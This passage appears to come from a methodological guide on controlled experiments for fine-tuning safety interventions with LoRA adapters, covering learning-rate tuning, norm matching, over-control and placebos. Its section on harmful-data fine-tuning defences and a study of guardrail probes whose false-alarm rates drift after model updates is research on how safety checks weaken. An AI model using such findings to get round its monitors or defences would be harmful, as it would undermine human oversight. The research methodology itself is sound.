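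Measuring an interaction also takes more runs than measuring a single effect. The estimate combines four rates instead of two, so reaching the same precision takes twice as many runs in each cell and four times as many overall.

### The same settings, or each condition at its best

Using the same settings for both conditions leaves the experimenter nothing to adjust in the intervention's favour. It also shows what happens when a developer adds the intervention to an existing recipe. But the recipe may suit one condition much better than the other. In *One Rate Is Not Enough* (2026), Llama-2-7B with plain LoRA averaged 66.2% accuracy at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, 77.6% near 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 61.1% at 5 × 10⁻⁴. The paper's proposed variant beat plain LoRA by 3.3 points at plain LoRA's best rate and by 13.7 points at the low end, so testing only at the low end would have made its advantage look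 about four times as large.

A default learning rate can also fail in some setups while working in others. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) reports full fine-tuning runs in which two of seven setups kept only 0 to 4% of their usefulness score at the default rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but 62 to 77% at the next lower and higher rates. These were single runs, so chance instability may be the cause. If such a collapse happened only in the treated condition of a safety test, readers would blame the intervention.

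Tuning each condition separately helps separate the intervention's effect from the adapter's. Lee and colleagues found that most differences between LoRA variants disappeared when each variant had its own tuned learning rate. Hossain and colleagues found that tuning also helped defences. The tuned versions of two defences reduced general ability less than the default versions in five of six cases.

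But tuning introduces its own bias. *LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) tuned each method's learning rate using three seeds per rate, and warns that the best rate's score on those same seeds is optimistic. If six rates are equally good and scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best three-seed average will be about 1.5 points too high. If only the treated condition is tuned this way, the bias will look like an effect of the intervention. Training with fresh seeds at the chosen rate removes this bias.

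The learning-rate search should also select for task skill, measured on separate validation data, rather than safety. If each condition used the rate that produced the fewest harmful answers, the untreated model would be trained at a rate where it learned almost nothing.

Tuning cannot separate the effects of two changes that always occur together. *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* (2026) compares adapters that differ in both their starting directions and how they set learning rates, and acknowledges that this comparison does not isolate the effect of the directions. A further condition such as LoRA+ can help, because it has unequal learning rates for A and B but random starting directions. Its average rank among the methods was only 8.43, so unequal rates alone probably do not explain the better results.

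### Equal update size

Harmful answers tend to increase with distance from the original weights, so it seems natural to compare models whose updates are equally large. If the treated model is still safer, a smaller update cannot be the reason. But the Frobenius norm does not show how strongly an update affects the network. That also depends on the inputs. If the update has singular values σᵢ, and qᵢ is the average squared component of the inputs along the i-th input direction, then

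squared norm = Σσᵢ², and average squared output = Σσᵢ²qᵢ.

Updates with singular values (5, 0) and (3, 4) both have a Frobenius norm of 5. If q, the average squared input along each right singular direction, is (9, 1) for both updates, their average squared outputs are 225 and 97.

*Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can mislead. The researchers took 18 trained adapters for two 8-billion-parameter models and made each update's singular values more even without changing its directions. Average scores rose from 68.0% to 72.1% on the trained tasks and from 69.6% to 72.8% on other tasks. As a control, they shrank the original adapters to match the edited ones in Frobenius norm. The edited adapters still scored 1.4 points higher on the trained tasks and 1.2 points higher on the others, which seems to show that evenness helps.

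At equal norm, however, the shrunken adapters' average squared output was still 2.88 times that of the edited adapters in the median matrix. When Tian and colleagues shrank the original adapters to equal output, the edited adapters scored 0.6 points lower on the trained tasks and 0.3 points higher on the others, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. Most of the benefit had come from weakening the adapters. These tests measured skill, not safety, but a defence that changes an update's shape could also pass an equal-norm test because it weakens the adapter's output.

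The norm also indicates little about what an adapter has learned. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that adapter norms rose steadily with the number of training steps but could not be used to identify the training objective. The SLICE experiments illustrate that matching only the starting sizes does not ensure that the final updates match.

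### When matching removes a real effect

Even with a perfect measure of update size, comparing models at equal size has a more basic problem, over-control. If an intervention works by limiting how far the weights move, this comparison removes its real effect. Smit, Boroumand and colleagues (2026), in *Not always towards the null*, analyse the same mistake in epidemiology. Holding a mediator constant, by statistical adjustment or matching, removes the part of the effect that passes through it.

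Suppose a penalty reduces the update's size from 4 to 2, and each unit of size adds 5 percentage points to the rate of harmful answers. The reduction in size alone then lowers the rate by 10 points. The table shows how the result depends on what else the penalty does.

| Other effects of the penalty | Total effect on harmful answers | Effect at equal update size |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 points fewer | None |
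| 4 points fewer | 14 points fewer | 4 points fewer |
| 3 points more | 7 points fewer | 3 points more |

If the penalty has no other effects, matching makes a useful penalty look ineffective. If its other effects are harmful, matching makes the penalty look dangerous, even though adding it makes the model safer overall.

Matching can exaggerate an effect too. In a simulated example by Smit and colleagues, higher education raised the risk of breast cancer by 2 percentage points overall but by 13 points after adjustment for smoking, because education also reduces smoking. In refusal training, the model may learn fewer refusals from a smaller update, so matching update sizes could hide a drawback of the intervention.

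Researchers can avoid this by reporting both comparisons. The unmatched comparison shows whether adding the penalty makes the model safer, and the matched one shows whether the penalty does anything that a smaller update would not. The matching method also matters, because rescaling a finished default adapter keeps its directions, while training with a lower learning rate may change them.

### Equal training loss or task skill

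Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend comparing models at equal task skill. This shows which of several equally useful models is safer, and it exposes interventions that merely slow learning. But this comparison can also over-control. When the training data are themselves harmful, as with insecure code, skill at the task is part of the misbehaviour, so an intervention that prevents the model from learning it has worked. The researcher should then match models on a skill that users want, such as writing code that runs.

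Training loss is easier to match but predicts behavior less well. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiments, a rank-1 adapter and full fine-tuning ended at nearly the same loss but produced very different rates of misalignment.

### Plotting harm against skill

Comparing the conditions at a single matching point may favour one of them. A researcher can instead train each condition at several learning rates, run every finished adapter at several scales, and plot each model's harmful-answer rate against its task skill. If the treated models fall on the untreated models' curve, the intervention does no more than weaker training would. If they fall below it, they are safer than equally skilled untreated models.

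Changing an adapter's scale, which is set by α, requires no further training. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025) presents a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. Raising α at test time consistently lowered the attacks' success rate and largely preserved the model's usefulness. Changing the learning rate also shifts the trade-off between security and usefulness, but each new learning rate requires another training run. Adapters such as PiSSA need to be converted to ordinary LoRA form before rescaling.

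In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) use data to show why a harm score alone can mislead. They fine-tuned three models on tasks in which half the training examples were harmful, and compared eight defences over three seeds. The table shows results in per cent for six of the defences on Qwen-3.5-4B trained on school mathematics. The last column gives the harm rate at each defence's skill level on a straight line between the model before fine-tuning and the model fine-tuned without a defence. A developer could reach any point on that line by randomly sending each request to one of those two models, so a useful defence should do better.

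| Method | Problems solved | Harmful answers | Harmful answers on the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 17.0 | 35.0 | 35.0 |
| No defence | 63.3 | 63.7 | 63.7 |
| SafeGrad | 54.2 | 49.5 | 58.1 |
| Booster | 42.7 | 71.5 | 50.9 |
| Lisa | 29.0 | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 26.7 | 36.0 | 41.0 |
| AsFT | 13.8 | 34.8 | Not applicable |
| SafeLoRA | 13.5 | 35.8 | Not applicable |

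AsFT and SafeLoRA have the lowest harm rates, but they solved fewer problems than the model did before fine-tuning. Entesari and Fazlyab prefer their own method because it learned the most of any method that kept harm near its starting level. Their method beats the line by 5 points, which is only about one standard error given how much its runs varied. SafeGrad beats the line by almost 9 points with twice the skill, so it may be the better choice for a developer who can accept more harmful answers.

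The comparison used only one learning rate, 10⁻⁵, and a scaling factor of 0.125. With these settings, the larger Qwen-3.5-9B solved 30.0% of the problems without a defence and 59.7% with Booster, so the undefended model may have needed a different learning rate. Booster's model had also received 20 passes of safety training beforehand, compared with 3 for most of the others.

### Checking that the untreated model learned the behaviour

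An intervention can prevent harm only if the untreated model becomes more harmful than it was before fine-tuning. In the experiments by Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, plain LoRA undid more than half of Llama's refusals, so there was a lot of harm to prevent. When Entesari and Fazlyab trained Llama-3.1-8B on poisoned sentiment data, harmful answers rose only from 78.6% to 91.0%. A defence that fully preserved the starting model's behaviour could therefore show an effect of only about 12 percentage points.

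The starting model needs checking too. Entesari and Fazlyab first trained each of their three models on safe answers, but this raised the harm rate on two of them, from 55.3% to 78.6% on Llama and from 43.4% to 54.6% on Qwen-3.5-9B. A defence that held harm at the "aligned" level in those two models left them less safe than the originals.

### Placebos, reversed signs and repeated runs

The adapter should be able to reach a placebo direction as easily as the real one, as it could with the vampire direction. For directions that the adapter writes to, a researcher can use a random mixture of B's columns as the placebo. B starts at zero in a default adapter, so the columns have to come from a finished untreated run. Several placebos are better than one, because a real direction with no special effect will beat all of 19 comparable placebos only one time in 20.

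Steering with the direction's sign reversed tests whether the direction's meaning matters. Suppose steering away from a trait cuts harmful answers by 12 points, and steering equally far towards it cuts them by 8. If disturbing the model has the same effect both ways and the sign's effect is equal and opposite, the disturbance accounts for 10 points of the 12-point cut and the sign for 2. The sample-size calculation for wassname's experiment gives the number of answers needed to detect a difference that small.

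Some interventions, such as blocking a direction v, have no reversed version, because multiplying the activations by I − vvᵀ has the same effect for v and −v. With preference data, researchers can reverse the intervention by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* used reversed preferences about harmlessness and about helpfulness, with all other settings equal. The helpfulness runs therefore control for the general effect of reversing preferences.

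Each condition needs several training runs with different seeds, because adding test questions does not reduce the variation between runs. Drake and Eberstadt's five LoRA runs on insecure code had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If both conditions in a comparison vary this much, the standard error of the difference between them is 2.2√(2/n), where n is the number of runs per condition. That is 3.1 points with one run, 1.8 with three and 1.4 with five.

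A second adapter is most informative when it differs from the first in the feature suspected of distorting the result. Changing only the scaling rule tests little more than changing the learning rate would. Full fine-tuning is a good test of whether a result generalises, but it changes the rank, the starting values and the frozen weights at once, so if the result fails, it is hard to tell why. A team would need an equivalence test to claim that the effect is the same under both adapters.

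### Paired adapters in LeakScale

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, measured how much a model's test score rises when it has seen the answers in training. Singh created 2,048 programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each has four possible answers and an arbitrary correct one that the model cannot work out. For each combination of model and language, one adapter trained on the answers to half of the tasks, and a second adapter trained on the answers to the other half. The effect is

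the average over tasks of (score of the adapter that saw the answer − score of the other adapter).

Each task serves as its own control, so differences in difficulty cancel. Both adapters have the same rank, settings and amount of training data, so the general effects of fine-tuning cancel too. If one adapter were δ points better on every task, this would add δ to the effect on half the tasks and subtract δ from the effect on the other half.

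| Model and language | Adapter scale in the test | Score without exposure, % | Score with exposure, % | Effect, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 0.44 | 25.0 | 35.7 | 10.7 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 0.41 | 24.7 | 31.9 | 7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 0.28 | 25.0 | 29.2 | 4.3 |
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 0.31 | 24.8 | 28.1 | 3.2 |

Random guessing would score 25%, so the adapters had learned nothing about answers they had not seen. Singh chose the adapter scale for each combination without using the main results and ran both adapters at that scale, so the comparison within each row is fair.

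Comparisons between rows are less reliable. Singh attributes the unequal effects to differences in how models and tasks respond to exposure, but the two largest effects occurred at the two largest scales. The Gemma SQL test also used a much higher sampling temperature, which makes answers more random. Each adapter came from a single training run, so Singh's confidence intervals cover variation between tasks but not between runs.

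This design would suit unlearning, since each of two adapters could remove a different half of a set of facts. It would underestimate the effect of refusal training, because a model that learns to refuse questions about explosives may also refuse questions about poisons. It cannot test a penalty on the whole update, because the penalty cannot be applied to only half of the questions.

### Safety and general adapters in a guardrail study

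Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied simple classifiers that flag harmful prompts from a model's activations. They set each classifier to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then measured how this false-alarm rate shifted when the model changed. In one experiment, they trained rank-16 adapters for Mistral-7B on general instructions (Alpaca) or on one of two safety data sets, with the same settings, for 25, 100 or 400 steps. Before training, they checked that each adapter left the model's activations exactly unchanged, which rules out several software errors.

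After 25 steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times its target with Alpaca and 21 times its target with PKU-SafeRLHF, one of the safety sets. But the two datasets did not change the model by the same amount in the same number of steps. At layer 12, the average activation for harmless prompts moved 1.3 to 1.8 times as far with PKU-SafeRLHF as with Alpaca, depending on the number of steps.

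The length of the shift alone probably does not explain the gap. Multiplying that length by the shift's cosine with the classifier's direction gives the movement along that direction. At 25 steps, this movement was 51.2 × 0.041 ≈ 2.1 for PKU-SafeRLHF and 28.9 × (−0.0013) ≈ −0.04 for Alpaca. If Alpaca's shift were as long as PKU-SafeRLHF's, its movement along that direction would still be only about −0.07.

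The experiment has only one run per condition. It also has only one general data set, Alpaca, so a difference in writing style between Alpaca and the safety sets might explain the result. A second general set, such as conversations about helpfulness in the same format as the safety data, would test this. Shire and Kim disclosed that one of the two safety sets, HH-harmless, contained some of their test prompts, so they treated the other, PKU-SafeRLHF, as the clean comparison.

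Their reporting of failed predictions is worth copying. They recorded 107 predictions across the study: 69 held, 24 failed, 5 lacked support, 3 were wrong by the study's refutation rule, and 6 had no clear verdict. At least 16 of the 24 failures had predicted too large an effect. In the adapter experiment, they expected that the damage would not shrink with further training, but it was greatest after 25 steps with every data set. They also predicted that the safety shift would align better with the classifier than a general shift of similar length would. They could not confirm this because the lengths differed, and their rule did not cover that case.

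### Which controls a small team can afford

| Confound | Symptom | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Less training overall | Harm and task skill fall together | Curve of harm against skill |
| Over-control | The effect disappears only at equal update size | Report matched and unmatched results |
| Badly tuned baseline | The better condition changes with the learning rate | Equal search for both conditions, then fresh seeds |
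| Floor or ceiling | The untreated model behaves much like the starting model | Check the untreated model first and adjust its training |
| General disturbance | A placebo or reversed version works too | Several placebos within the adapter's reach, and a reversed sign |
| Wrong reference model | The model changes before training starts | Compare activations and the first loss value with the expected ones |
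| Collapse | Garbled answers or failure on hard tasks | Test coherence and difficult skills |
| Dependence on one adapter | The effect disappears under another adapter that leaves room for it | Second adapter or full fine-tuning, separately tuned |
| Chance differences between runs | Seeds disagree | At least three seeds per condition |

A team can check the model before the first training step, test its general abilities, and rescale finished adapters to plot part of the curve, all without extra training. The untreated run should come first, so that if that model does not misbehave, the team can change the settings before starting the other runs.

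Fifteen adapter runs would cover most of the table. The team could use six to try three learning rates with and without the intervention, and the other nine to train three fresh seeds each of the untreated, treated and placebo conditions at the chosen rates. If the team can do only six runs, three treated and three untreated seeds at a learning rate known to work for that model would probably be more useful than six learning rates with one seed each.

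Full fine-tuning is the control a small team is least likely to be able to run, because it needs so much GPU memory. Training a second adapter with a different rank or on different layers needs less memory, but it cannot show whether the result is specific to LoRA.
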